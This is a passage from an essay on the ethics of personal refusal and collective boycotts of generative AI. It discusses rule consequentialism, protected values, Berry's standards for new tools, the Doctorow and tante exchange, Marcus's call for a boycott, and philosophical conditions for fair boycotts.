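Suppose the editor knows, without bias, that using the model this once would be for the best. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, thinks she would be irrational to refuse. If a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases, he says, it is an excellent rule of thumb, but following it in a case known to be an exception is "superstitious rule-worship". He imagines sailors with an almanac that gives their correct position 99 times out of 100. A navigator who has worked out his position directly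 and is sure of it would be foolish to trust the almanac instead.

Smart discusses a case similar to secret AI use. During a drought, the authorities forbid people to water their gardens. One man knows that nearly everyone will obey and that the little water he needs won't matter. He secretly waters a hidden flower bed and gives the flowers anonymously to a home for old ladies. Many people would object that it would be terrible if everyone did the same. Smart, borrowing a distinction from A. K. Stout, replies that this objection can mean two things. It may be a warning that the man's example will lead others to water their gardens, which is a real consequence he should consider, or it may be about what would happen if everyone did it, even though they won't. Smart thinks only the warning gives the man a reason to stop, and it has little force if nobody finds out.

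Even so, Smart has reservations about the man's behaviour. He says that someone with such a secret would find it hard to urge others to obey the rule, and that the resulting strain might do as much harm as the flowers do good. He also accepts that people judge badly when their own interests are involved. A man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may do better to follow ordinary morality. In practice, then, Smart and Hare would give the editor similar advice. They both think that whether a particular act is really right depends on its results.

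Hooker disagrees, because he thinks the rules themselves determine what is right. He answers the charge of rule worship first by arguing that the best code would include an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so the editor could use the model to illustrate a flood warning. This rule applies only when much more is at stake than usual, so it doesn't require her to use the model for every small benefit. Second, he denies that rule consequentialists must be trying to produce as much good as possible. They may instead want to act in a way they can defend impartially, and believe that this means following the best rules.

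Hooker's answers work well for disasters but less well for the flower bed, where breaking the rule does only a little good. There he relies on the claim that his theory fits our moral convictions better than its rivals do. Most people think it wrong to break a promise for a slightly better result, and rule consequentialism explains why. Smart wouldn't accept this evidence, because he thinks ordinary moral opinion is partly superstition. The evidence is also weaker for AI than for promises, because many people see nothing wrong with asking a machine for a picture, while nearly everyone disapproves of casual promise-breaking.

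Critics have also argued that rule consequentialism collapses into judging each act by its results. Suppose the rule is "never use the image model". The results would be better if it made an exception for flood warnings, and better still with another for blind readers who need pictures described. If we keep adding every exception that improves the results, the rule will permit exactly the uses that case-by-case judgement would. Smart makes a similar point about a code that includes the rule "do whatever has the best results". This rule would conflict with any other rule in the code whenever following the other rule was not for the best.

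Hooker replies that a rule with dozens of exceptions would be hard to teach, would tempt people to decide that one of the exceptions applied to them, and would leave others unsure what to expect. This is a good defence of rules for a whole society, but it helps a lone refuser less, since she has nobody to teach and can easily remember three exceptions. She still has to worry about temptation, so the wording of her exceptions matters. She can check whether an exception for models trained only on licensed drawings applies, but an exception for "when it really matters" will seem to apply whenever she has a deadline.

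### A good rule that few people follow

Rule consequentialists ask what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a rule, but refusers usually live among people who don't accept theirs. Hooker discusses David Lyons's objection about a rule that requires everyone to make some sacrifice for the environment. If others ignore the rule, a person who follows it makes the sacrifice and may achieve nothing. Douglas Portmore developed this into an objection to Parfit's version of the theory. If a person's sacrifice would do no good and wouldn't lead anyone else to join in, she seems to have no sufficient reason to make it, although the theory requires her to.

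Parfit answered that the best rules have to work well whether many people accept them or only a few. One such rule would be not to make sacrifices that "would do no good whatever". With this rule, rule consequentialism no longer requires pointless sacrifices, but it also gives the refuser less support. If hardly anyone joins her and her abstention achieves nothing, the theory now implies, as the inefficacy objection does, that she need not abstain.

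Still, "no good whatever" is a strong condition. If a refuser has a small chance of making a large difference, as Kagan's chicken buyer does, her expected effect is not zero, so Parfit's exception doesn't apply. She might fall under some other exception for sacrifices that do very little good, but someone would have to show that the best code includes it.

Kant's test avoids this difficulty because its result doesn't depend on how many people actually follow the maxim. A person can have a duty not to make false promises even if everyone around them makes them. So whether it matters how many people join the editor depends on the purpose of her rule. If she avoids the image model to reduce carbon emissions, the number matters a great deal, but if she avoids it because an illustrator has asked people not to use drawings stolen from her, the editor has the same reason to respect that request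 when everyone else ignores it.

### "Whatever the benefits"

In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected value" for a value that a person says must not be traded for any amount of benefit. They found that people with protected values often cared little about the amount of harm, so that a small violation seemed about as bad as a large one. These people also tended to get angry at the idea of a trade-off, or to deny that one was necessary.

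The best-known study of protected values about a technology concerns genetically modified food. In 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published a survey of American adults whose sample matched the population in gender, age and income. They found that 64% opposed genetic modification of food. Of these opponents, 71% (45% of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were more disgusted than other respondents at the thought of eating such food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after controlling for views about risks and benefits. The researchers concluded that evidence about safety would not persuade many of the opponents.

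Edward Royzman, Corey Cusimano and colleagues challenged this conclusion in later papers. They argued that people oppose the food mainly because they think it is dangerous and not very useful, and that the survey made their opposition look more absolute than it is. This is plausible because someone who is asked to imagine that the risks are tiny may not believe it, and may answer based on the risks she expects. Baron and Sarah Leshner had already reported in 2000 that people often gave up a supposedly absolute value when they considered cases with a very large benefit and a very small or unlikely harm.

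The absolute opponents agreed with a statement about prohibition, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how many Americans follow a personal rule of abstaining. The study shows that many people say no benefit could change their minds about a technology, but not that they would stick to this if the benefit were real, or that they are right.

### Berry's standards and the Amish

A refuser who wants a firm rule still has to decide what it should forbid. Wendell Berry published an unusually detailed answer in his 1987 essay *Why I Am Not Going to Buy a Computer*. He wrote by hand, and his wife typed his work on a typewriter they had bought in 1956. The essay lists nine standards for replacing an old tool with a new one:

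1. It should cost less than the old tool.
2. It should be at least as small in scale.
3. It should do clearly better work.
4. It should use less energy.
5. If possible, it should run on some form of solar energy, such as the energy of the human body.
6. A person of ordinary intelligence should be able to repair it, given the right equipment.
7. People should be able to buy it and have it repaired as near home as possible.
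8. It should come from a small, privately owned shop that will take it back for repairs.
9. It should not replace or disrupt anything good that already exists, including family and community relationships.

Some of these standards are moral and others are closer to household economy. Together they are very strict, and the computer failed several. But Berry compares each new tool with the one it would replace, so he doesn't have to reject everything modern, and a better hand saw from the local hardware shop might pass.

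*Harper's Magazine* reprinted the essay and printed letters from readers, many of them hostile. One joked that Berry had found writers a handy alternative to the computer, a wife. Berry objected that his critics knew nothing about his marriage and had assumed he was exploiting her. The joke does point to a weakness in his ninth standard. Berry saw the typing as part of a good working partnership that a computer might disrupt, but a reader who saw it as unpaid drudgery would consider ending it a reason to buy a computer. Refusers who apply a standard like this have to decide what is good about the old arrangement, and should probably ask everyone who is part of it.

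Old Order Amish communities make such decisions together. Each church district, usually a few dozen households, has its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules for daily life. Members affirm it before communion, normally twice a year. When a new device appears, leaders and members consider how it would affect the community, sometimes after a few families have tried it. Districts reach different decisions, but most forbid members to own cars. Many ban telephones in the house but allow one in a shed that several families share.

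Most Amish people will also accept a lift or hire a driver. Their main worry about cars is that families who owned them would live, work and shop further apart, and an occasional hired ride has much less of that effect. Accepting rides can look hypocritical to outsiders, and it would be hypocritical if the Amish thought cars were evil in themselves. We need to know the purpose of a rule before we can say whether an exception is inconsistent with it.

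The Amish approach also addresses Hare's worry about bias better than Berry's does. Berry applies his standards to himself, but an Amish farmer who wants a tractor has to persuade people who won't benefit from it. The drawback for the farmer is that adults who have accepted baptism are expected to obey the *Ordnung* even when they disagree with it.

### Artists who rarely use AI

Between March and May 2024, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists living in the United States, who drew the line in several places. Eight said they never used generative AI, six said they rarely did, and one said sometimes. The researchers had invited people with positive or negative attitudes, but mostly sceptics came forward, and the researchers don't claim the group is representative.

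One participant, who writes fan fiction and embroiders, had used a language model once, to explain a technical concept. She felt guilty afterwards and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values", because the companies had trained the model without people's consent and AI art had taken away jobs. Hare would expect this reaction from someone with a firm intuitive principle. Yet she was less strict about AI in general. She thought using it for one's own purposes was perhaps fine, but was much less comfortable with people profiting from it or taking away jobs.

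Other participants also cared about the circumstances. A science-fiction writer had few objections to private or non-profit use but wanted more regulation and openness when money was involved. A fan artist compared training on stolen pictures to tracing another artist's work, which fan artists condemn, and compared training with permission to using a template that its creator had offered for others to use. Another participant agreed that permission would make AI much more ethical but worried that people would use the models to make derogatory pictures.

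How often participants used AI was not a reliable guide to these views. One who never used it had a neutral attitude to it, and one who liked it used it only rarely. Someone may abstain completely without having a moral rule, while someone who uses AI twice a year, only for private experiments and only with models trained by permission, may be following her rule perfectly.

A rule based on consent or profit also has a practical advantage over total abstention, because a company can see what it would have to change to win the refuser back.

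### Doctorow, tante and purity

In February 2026 two well-known critics of the technology industry argued publicly about whether refusing AI is just a search for purity. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, wrote on his blog, Pluralistic, that he checked each post for typos with a language model, which he ran on his laptop using the free program Ollama. It caught three or four mistakes a day, and about half the errors it flagged weren't errors. He expected some readers to be offended, and accused them in advance of "purity culture".

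Doctorow argued that anyone who avoids technology with immoral origins would have to avoid nearly all technology. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was a racist, and Doctorow traced the internet partly to war criminals at the RAND Corporation. He also thought this kind of purity culture reduces politics to careful shopping. He thought it better to take a technology away from bad owners by making free versions of it.

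*A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)* (Hähnel, 2026) quotes the main points of *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*, in which the German technology critic tante replied to Doctorow. tante called Doctorow's opponent "a ridiculous made-up figure", because most critics object to how companies make these systems and how people use them, not to the character of the inventors. But he agreed that demanding purity leads nowhere. He suggested that Doctorow could instead have said he knew the criticisms and was trying to limit the problems by using a small open model and checking its results. tante also thought that many of the usual criticisms probably didn't apply strongly to a typo-checker.

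Doctorow returned to the subject in July, in Pluralistic's *Discernment*. He wrote that running his model produced no more carbon than blurring a picture in an image editor, and that his network logs showed that it neither sent nor received data. He also argued that copying published works to analyse them is not wrong, since a rule against it would also rule out search engines and the *Oxford English Dictionary*. He answers some objections much better than others.

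| Objection to using a language model | Does a small free model on one's own laptop avoid it? |
|---|---|
| It uses electricity and water | Largely, apart from what went into training it |
| It gives private data to AI companies | Yes |
| It pays AI companies | Yes |
| It makes people worse writers | Probably, if they only ask it to find typos |
| It depends on badly paid data labelling | No, if its makers used such labour |
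| Its makers copied people's work without consent | No, unless the copying was acceptable |

A refuser who is concerned only about energy and privacy has little reason to object to Doctorow's typo-checker, but one who cares about consent still has a reason, unless Doctorow is right that the copying was harmless. Doctorow and the second refuser disagree about whether training a model wrongs anyone, and accusing her of purity doesn't settle that.

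Doctorow accused his critics of "goalpost-moving", saying they raised a new objection each time he answered the last. Some of them may have disliked AI first and looked for reasons later. But a critic can also have several good reasons and drop one while keeping the rest. It would be fairer to ask her which facts would change her mind. If none would, she should present her refusal as absolute and stop giving energy use as the reason.

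Critics accused Doctorow of inconsistency too. Hong Minhee, a programmer who wants the public to take control of language models, reports in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world* (2026) that tante had noticed a double standard. Doctorow won't open a Bluesky account because he objects to the company's centralised control of the network, yet he calls it purism when others refuse AI on principle. Doctorow's own post gives a slightly different reason, which is that signing up would bind him permanently to "totally unacceptable and dangerous terms of service", even if he later moved to his own server. He is objecting to what the company demands of its users now, which is compatible with his view that bad inventors don't taint a technology. But he is still refusing a useful product because of a company's conduct, while staying on Twitter, so he can hardly dismiss everyone else who does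 something similar as a careful shopper.

His example of the transistor defeats the rule "never use a technology with immoral origins", because anyone who holds that rule breaks it by using a computer. She could reply with a narrower rule, such as not using a tool she can reasonably do without while its makers continue to profit from a wrong. Shockley died in 1989 and gains nothing from her laptop, and she would find it far harder to live without transistors than without a chatbot. The narrower rule may still forbid replacing her laptop every two years.

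Acting inconsistently is different from having an inconsistent rule. A dentist who eats sweets is still right that sugar damages teeth. If the editor refuses AI but buys clothes made in sweatshops, she may be weak-willed, or may never have thought about the clothes. Her shopping gives her no reason to start using the image model, but it does weaken her position when she criticises other people for using it, and it should make her wonder whether she really holds the principle she claims.

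Consistency can also burden other people. Hong reads Korean more easily than English and found ordinary machine translation too crude for tante's argument. tante's website appeared to feed rubbish to the programs that collect text for language models, so Hong copied the essay out by hand and gave it to a model. tante acted consistently with his views, but he made his essay harder to read for people who aren't fluent in English. A rule about how others may read one's work needs more justification than a rule about one's own typing.

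Hähnel adds that people with children and mortgages often can't afford to refuse. He suggests smaller steps, such as persuading an employer to use AI agents less heavily to save money, which would also save energy. Such a step falls short of total abstention but still reduces the harm. Berry similarly admitted at the start of his essay that he depended on energy companies he didn't admire, and said he hoped to depend on them less. That dependence was a reason to use less electricity and did not justify buying a computer.

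## Refusing together: when a boycott is fair

Wendell Berry could try to depend less on energy companies without asking anyone to join him, but a refuser who wants a company to change its conduct usually needs other people. Once she organises them, she also has to justify the pressure the group puts on the company and on everyone who relies on it, even if she is right that the company is doing wrong.

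### Marcus's call for a boycott

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called that September for the public to boycott the technology. His argument runs like this:

1. The leading AI companies are knowingly doing something irreversible and extremely dangerous, by their own admission and without public consent.
2. They are already causing harm, and things could get much worse.
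3. They have no serious plan for dealing with the risks.
4. The government, which is too close to the industry, has no such plan either.
5. So the time has come for a public boycott.

As evidence of the admission, Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it doesn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI in line with human values.

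Marcus doesn't worry much about extinction, because he thinks people are too resilient and widely scattered. He fears smaller catastrophes, such as AI-designed pathogens, wars that start with AI disinformation, and attacks on vital infrastructure. He thinks today's models are dangerous because they are unreliable rather than too clever. Hubinger's remark concerns far more capable machines than the ones Marcus objects to, so it supports him less than it seems to. The second premise has broader support. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus lists fake pornography, phishing scams, disinformation, surveillance, damage to artists and writers, and a wave of hacking, though he adds that the effects on jobs have been milder than some people expected.

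Marcus wants companies to stop building, or at least releasing, AI that people can't trust, and to stop connecting it to the internet, until there are better technical and political answers. He would rather the government acted, and calls a boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort".

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. Marcus also needs to assume either that a boycott would help or that people should join one whether or not it helps. The assumption he needs depends on what the boycotters would be trying to do.

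### Four things a boycott can be

In *Boycotts and the social enforcement of justice*, the philosopher Linda Radzik (2017) describes four things boycotters may be doing: avoiding complicity, protesting, punishing or coercing. She thinks each description fits some boycotts and makes them hard to justify for a different reason. We can test these descriptions by imagining that a million people answer Marcus's call.

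Boycotters who want to avoid complicity in a wrong need to show that using AI contributes to it, and that their contribution matters enough to justify what they give up. This motive fits Marcus's complaint better than it fits a complaint about past copying, because most of the risks he fears lie in the future, and next month's subscriptions can help fund them. But a person can stop contributing alone, so a wish to avoid complicity doesn't explain why a million people should act together.

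If the boycotters are protesting, they are telling the companies and the public that nobody agreed to these risks. They need good grounds for saying so, but they can succeed even if the companies sell as much as before. Their protest is hard to interpret, because a cancelled subscription looks the same whether the customer fears extinction, objects to the copying of books or has found a cheaper chatbot. They could explain their reasons in a public statement, as the Association for Human Mathematics does. A critic might ask why they don't just publish the statement and keep using AI. They could answer that people take a complaint more seriously from someone who has given something up.

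If boycotters are punishing the companies, they have to show that the companies are guilty and that the penalty fits the offence. Christopher Mills and Saprai (2018), in *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, draw on Radzik for two worries. Many separate decisions not to buy may add up to a far heavier penalty than the wrong deserves, and it is unclear how much proof boycotters should have before they act. A million people who each cancel a $20 monthly subscription take $20 million a month from the industry, and nobody decides when the penalty is large enough. They would also penalise a cautious company as heavily as a reckless one. Marcus doesn't seem to have punishment in mind, because he would end the boycott once the companies reformed, whereas people who wanted to punish past recklessness might reasonably continue it.

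If the boycotters are coercing, they make demands about what the companies do next and withhold their custom until the companies meet them. Radzik regards this as the standard kind of boycott, according to *Sweatshop Boycotts* (Peng and Powell, 2024), and it fits Marcus's proposal best. The boycotters need a legitimate demand that the target can meet, and should do no more damage than the demand justifies. They should normally have tried gentler methods first. Marcus testified to the US Senate three and a half years before his essay, and says that nothing substantial has come to a vote since. No company has a right to anyone's custom, so each of the million is free to leave. But together they might force a change on other customers, employees and voters who had no say in it.

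### Why any one person should join

People who boycott a company together can influence it even when none of them could alone. The AI company in the earlier example has so much spare capacity that it would revise its plans only if 4 million of its 10 million subscribers left. One cancellation achieves practically nothing, but if 5 million people leave together, the company has to respond. The boycotters can also tell the company what would bring them back, and it has a reason to listen.

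The inefficacy objection is about one person's abstention, so it doesn't show that 5 million people have no reason to boycott together. But if 5 million leave, any one of them could have stayed without changing the result, and if only 100,000 leave, each of them gives up the tool for nothing. So even if a subscriber has a good reason to want the boycott to happen, it isn't obvious that she has a reason to take part.

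Mills and Saprai think this kind of dependence on other people is a problem for anyone who justifies boycotts by their results. If a person may boycott only when the boycott is likely to work, they argue, her permission depends on strangers. She would also have to estimate the boycotters' market power and how attached the company is to its practices, which customers can rarely find out. Mills and Saprai instead base the permission on conscience and integrity, so it covers symbolic boycotts with little prospect of success.

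A consequentialist can answer the point about knowledge by working with probabilities, as Kagan does. The point about strangers is more persuasive for a single customer than for an organiser. It would be strange if someone who despised a newspaper had to predict its sales before she could stop buying it. But someone who urges millions of people to withdraw their money ought to consider whether it will do any good.

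Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal*, gives the individual a different reason to join. She accepts that most single purchases violate nobody's rights, and thinks that boycotting often demands too much of one person, given how little harm they can expect to prevent. But she thinks that when people could achieve something morally important together but not alone, each has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can do it. One obstacle is that everybody believes nobody else is willing. A person can help remove it by signalling that they will act if enough others do. At the very least, they shouldn't give others a reason to think nobody cares.

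The signal has to be believable. Lawford-Smith imagines being impressed by a stranger who announces on her T-shirt that she will offset all her emissions if other people do, until she finds activists around the corner handing out the shirts for free. A signal that requires some sacrifice is harder to fake, so publicly boycotting a product may be the best one available. A signal's meaning also depends on where the person is. Someone who eats at a vegan café in a city full of them may just like the food. If an effective organisation already exists, Lawford-Smith thinks signals that require little sacrifice are good enough, because people who send them are identifying themselves with a known cause. Joining the Association for Human Mathematics is free, for example, but members put their names to definite promises in front of their colleagues.

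Lawford-Smith argues that a boycott could be too much to ask of someone as a way of avoiding harm, yet not too much to ask as a signal. Following Robert Goodin, she holds that how much we can ask depends on the good at stake, and a group that could change an industry is worth far more than the small expected benefit of one person not buying a T-shirt. Her argument would fail if each person had a fixed budget for doing good, as Jan Narveson suggests, because the boycott would use up the same share of it either way.

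Lawford-Smith also says that the effects of signals grow exponentially, as each person influences others who then influence more. That is true only if each signaller brings in more than one other person on average. If each brings in only half a person on average, one person's signal adds half a person, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of about one. That would still double the effect of her own cancellation.

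Her argument gives no reason to abstain in secret, since nobody would receive the signal. It may not always require abstaining in public either. A subscriber could sign a pledge to cancel once 4 million others had signed. She would not risk giving up the tool for nothing, though people might doubt a promise that requires so little of her before the threshold is reached.

### Pressure without a vote

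The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued in 2012 that a boycott can be wrong even if it succeeds in a good cause. He compares it to a rich person bribing politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor. The policy may be an improvement, but it would be wrong to bring it about through bribery. Hussain thinks that citizens who use their buying power to change society are doing something like making law, and should accept limits similar to those on lawmaking.

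His worry is easier to share when one dislikes the boycotters' cause. *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?*, a short notice from Stanford's democracy research centre (CDDRL), gives the examples of pharmacies that stock the morning-after pill and a supermarket that sells books some customers find offensive. If consumers may press companies to treat animals better, it seems that other consumers may press these shops to stop selling these products.

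Ryusuke Matsuo's *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?* (2023), an article in Japanese on whether ethical consumption threatens liberal democracy, lists five values that Hussain wants to protect: basic liberties, political equality, democratic deliberation, legitimate coercion and limits on political conflict in daily life. Hussain illustrates the danger to equality with a boycott of Mexico. After its government voted in 1975 for a United Nations resolution that called Zionism a form of racism, many American Jews cancelled holidays there. Palestinians had far less money to put similar pressure on a government. The last value reflects Hussain's fear that if people could boycott each other at any time, for any reason, they could no longer deal with one another despite their disagreements.

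Hussain therefore sets six conditions for boycotts that aim to change society. Fink and Schubert quote them in full in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. Marcus's proposal meets some of them more easily than others.

| Hussain's condition | Marcus's boycott |
|---|---|
| It deprives nobody of basic liberties | Probably met, since losing a chatbot takes away no basic liberty |
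| It serves a reasonable idea of the common good | Met, since he wants to protect the public from catastrophe |
| The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue | Arguable: he says nothing substantial has come to a vote in the Senate |
| A representative and deliberative process guides it | Not met by one person's essay; organisers would have to consult widely |
| That process produces standards and arguments for future laws | Partly met, though lawmakers would need a precise definition of "reliable" |
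| It aims to raise awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue onto the legislative agenda | Largely met, though he wants companies to pause without waiting for a law |

Hussain doesn't apply these conditions to everyone who refuses a product. As Fink and Schubert point out, he leaves out people who only want to keep their hands clean or express themselves, so Balaam could go on avoiding AI without consulting anybody. Hussain also makes an exception where the law is plainly unjust, as it was under apartheid. And he exempts people who shop only for price and quality, because he thinks markets need such shoppers to make people better off.

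Fink and Schubert object to this last exemption. A boycotter who is breaking Hussain's conditions could become exempt by caring only about getting a bargain, which hardly seems a moral improvement. A shopper's motive also doesn't determine how much she changes society. If a million people leave an AI company for a cheaper rival, they may affect the company as much as a million boycotters would. Hussain himself accepts that ordinary shoppers have created new kinds of work and even new cities. He could answer that only the boycotters try to impose their will on somebody, but then he would need an argument that depends on their intentions and not just on the changes they cause.

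### What boycotters owe the public

Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald reply, on Matsuo's account, that Hussain is too optimistic about ordinary politics. Companies already influence it by lobbying, donating and advertising, and consumers acting together can partly offset that influence. Marcus's complaint that the US government is too close to the AI industry is an example of this concern. Barry and MacDonald also reject the comparison with bribery, because bribing a politician corrupts a public decision, while pressing a company to do more than the law requires leaves the law unchanged. They add that Hussain's third condition is nearly useless in practice, because it is rarely clear when a legislature has finished addressing a complicated problem.

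This is convincing when boycotters want a company to exceed a legal minimum, for example by paying data labellers more. It is less convincing when they want a pause in AI development that voters have considered and rejected. They would then be using their money to get what they had failed to win by argument. But they wouldn't be overturning a law, since a vote to permit a product doesn't oblige anyone to buy it.

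Brian Berkey objects that not every good change should become law. People may want a company to drop its sexist advertisements but think that a legal ban would threaten free speech. Berkey agrees with Hussain that citizens should settle important matters democratically, but he counts public debate about how people ought to behave as part of democracy, whether or not it leads to legislation. On his view, mathematicians who want their profession to disapprove of machine-written papers can campaign for that without wanting a law against such papers.

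Valentin Beck (2018) also defends boycotts as a legitimate form of protest, and suggests that campaigners follow criteria such as proportionality and transparency. According to Matsuo, a proportionate boycott doesn't damage the company excessively compared with the wrong it has done, and does only limited harm to people who aren't responsible. This requires organisers to make reasonable demands and specify what the company has to do. Matsuo says transparency requires them to give the public accurate information, including their evidence of wrongdoing, and to explain why their demands are appropriate. Barry and MacDonald want boycotters to doubt their own information, look for more if they can get it easily, and hold back if they can't find reasonable grounds. They also want boycotters to stay alert to any power they have over the people they are trying to influence.

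Marcus does well on transparency, since he publishes his reasons and quotes the companies' own staff. It is harder to say whether his boycott would be proportionate. If the companies are running a serious risk of catastrophe, almost any loss of revenue would be proportionate, but Marcus admits that some of the warnings may be exaggerated or just marketing. His demands also vary in precision. A company would know how to disconnect its models from the internet, but not how reliable they must be before he would trust them.

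These criteria don't solve the problem of the pharmacy. Opponents of the morning-after pill could run a campaign that was open, carefully researched and, in their own view, proportionate. Hussain and Matsuo would both forbid the campaign if it took away a basic liberty, but its supporters would deny that anyone has a basic liberty to buy the pill. A fair procedure can rule out bullying and carelessness, but boycotters still have to argue about whether their cause is good.

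### Workers and bystanders

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote a 1996 article called *Should we boycott boycotts?* According to Peng and Powell, she finds a boycott less troubling if it presses a company to stop doing wrong than if it penalises someone for an opinion. But she doesn't approve of every boycott with a just cause, because a boycott may hurt third parties.

Some philosophers go further than Mills and condemn all boycotts that target opinions. Tomhave and Vopat, whose framework Peng and Powell adopt, think that people should answer ideas only with arguments. On their view, it would be wrong to boycott an AI company merely because its chief executive said that artists deserve no payment, but it could be right to boycott the company for taking artists' work, if the boycott did more good than harm overall. The two kinds of boycott are sometimes hard to separate, since an executive's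 opinion about artists may be good evidence of what the company will do next.

Peng and Powell apply the test of good and harm to sweatshops, which are factories with low pay, long hours and poor or dangerous conditions. They ask whether a boycott would hurt the workers by reducing demand for what they make. They also ask whether the workers would suffer if the company gave in, since it may employ fewer people if it has to pay for better wages or safer buildings. Much depends on whether the workers are free to leave. A woman who chose a bad factory job probably had worse alternatives, so losing it would leave her worse off, whereas one who works under threat of violence would rather be somewhere else.

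In the 1990s, activists used the press to shame Nike, Adidas and Reebok over conditions at their Indonesian suppliers. Nike's sales kept growing, so the campaign didn't hurt workers by reducing demand. The companies promised higher wages, and under American pressure the Indonesian government doubled the real minimum wage. A study by Makioka, cited by Peng and Powell, found that employment fell by about 30% in the targeted firms. Workers in such factories earned about $6 a day, adjusted for local prices, while more than half of Indonesians lived on less than $2.

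Peng and Powell grant that workers who keep their jobs get a pay rise of 10% to 20%. If two of three workers earning $6 a day keep their jobs, together they gain between $1.20 and $2.40 a day. If the third has to take work that pays $2 a day, she loses $4, which is more than the other two gain. But an earlier study by Harrison and Scorse found that the targeted campaign, as distinct from the minimum wage, raised pay without reducing employment. If they are right, the campaign looks much better. Peng and Powell prefer Makioka's result because he compared the targeted firms with others that had previously had similar employment trends.

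Their second case is Bangladesh, where 1,129 people died when the Rana Plaza garment factory collapsed in 2013. Many international clothing brands then agreed to buy only from factories that met certain safety standards, which amounted to boycotting the rest. A study that Powell co-wrote found that by 2017 the country had about 1.13 million (28%) fewer garment workers than it would otherwise have had. If the reforms prevented one disaster on the same scale, they saved a life for roughly every thousand jobs lost. Peng and Powell say that a reasonable person could easily judge this wrong. However, the estimate covers the whole reaction to the disaster, including shoppers and buyers who stayed away independently, so the agreements probably caused only part of the job losses.

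Peng and Powell approve of boycotting goods that the Chinese government forces Uyghurs to make in Xinjiang. If demand falls, the government may force fewer people to work. If it sells the goods in China instead, the boycott achieves nothing but probably does little harm. The boycott has to be narrow, though, because refusing everything from China would also hurt people who chose their jobs. Peng and Powell base all these verdicts on workers' welfare, and they accept that someone who thinks sweatshop owners fail to respect their workers' dignity would probably approve of all three boycotts.

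An engineer who loses her job at an AI company can usually find another good one, but someone who labels training data in a poor country may be in much the same position as an Indonesian shoe worker. If boycotters demand better pay for labellers, they should consider whether the company would respond by hiring fewer. If they demand a pause, as Marcus does, and the company agrees, many labellers may have no work at all, and the translator at the refugee charity would lose a useful tool. These losses may be acceptable if the pause prevents a catastrophe, but organisers still have to count them, even though the companies are to blame for the danger.

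### A firm or a whole technology

Most boycotts target particular companies. People who join QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's chatbot, can switch to a rival chatbot and give up very little. Switching hurts OpenAI both by taking away customers and by giving them to its rivals. People who give up generative AI altogether lose much more, and no company falls behind its competitors if all of them lose customers at the same rate.

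Boycotting every company also gives each one less reason to reform. If one company disconnects its models from the internet and boycotters still avoid it, it gains nothing from the reform. Boycotters could solve this by judging companies separately and returning to the first one that complied, but they would then be boycotting unsafe companies rather than the technology itself.

Marcus goes some way towards this. He would end the boycott if the leading companies reformed, and he doesn't object to older kinds of AI such as search engines and route planners, which he considers predictable. Boycotters could switch to these for some tasks, but not for others, such as drafting letters. But he also thinks that nobody knows how to make language models reliable, and that the industry may have to start again with a different kind of AI. When people object that China would simply carry on, he answers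 that it is time to make a deal with China. Only governments can sign such a deal, though a company that was losing customers might lobby for one.

Some refusers would object to generative AI however well the companies behaved, perhaps because they think only people should write poems. A company could satisfy them only by leaving the business. Since they have nothing to bargain over, it makes more sense to see them as protesting or avoiding complicity than as coercing anyone. So they don't need to show that their boycott will change what a company does.

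The fairness of a boycott also depends on its target. Suppose a small firm trained its language model only on books it had licensed. People who object to unlicensed copying would have no reason to boycott the firm, and doing so would harm an innocent company. People who share Marcus's view that all language models are unreliable would have some reason to boycott it. Before boycotting a whole technology, then, refusers should check that their objection applies to everyone who makes it.

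In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Alice Cecile (2026) agrees with other critics that AI risks terrible harm, but tells them that "we cannot boycott it out of existence". She allows that boycotts might help, but doesn't think they will work. She is probably right that they won't abolish AI, but Marcus is asking for less. Consumers who can't get rid of a technology may still be able to change how companies build or release it, which requires fewer people and a demand that at least one company can meet.

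## What boycotts and personal example have achieved

Whether Marcus or Cecile is right about boycotts depends partly on what earlier ones have achieved. Most of the evidence concerns businesses such as food brands and carmakers, but two recent campaigns were about AI.

### How often companies give in

The psychologist Monroe Friedman searched news reports for American consumer boycotts between 1970 and 1980 and found 90. By his count, the boycotters won all or part of what they demanded in 24 of them (about 27%).

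Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, studied why some publicly traded companies gave in to boycotts that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005 (*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, 2008). Sources differ on how many gave in. A summary from King's business school, quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, puts the figure at 53 of 144 companies, or 37%. King's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network gives 25% for the same article. King, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Sarah Soule later studied 210 boycotts and found that companies gave in to about 22% of them, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

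These rates are higher than a sceptic might expect, but they combine very different concessions. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. The boycott succeeded, but it is far easier for a carmaker to withdraw an advertisement than to stop making cars.

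A bigger problem is that newspapers don't report every boycott. Suppose activists call 1,000 boycotts and newspapers cover 200 of them, of which 50 succeed. A researcher who relies on newspapers will report a success rate of 25%. If only 16 of the other 800 succeed, the true rate is below 7%. These numbers are invented, but unreported boycotts probably do usually fail.

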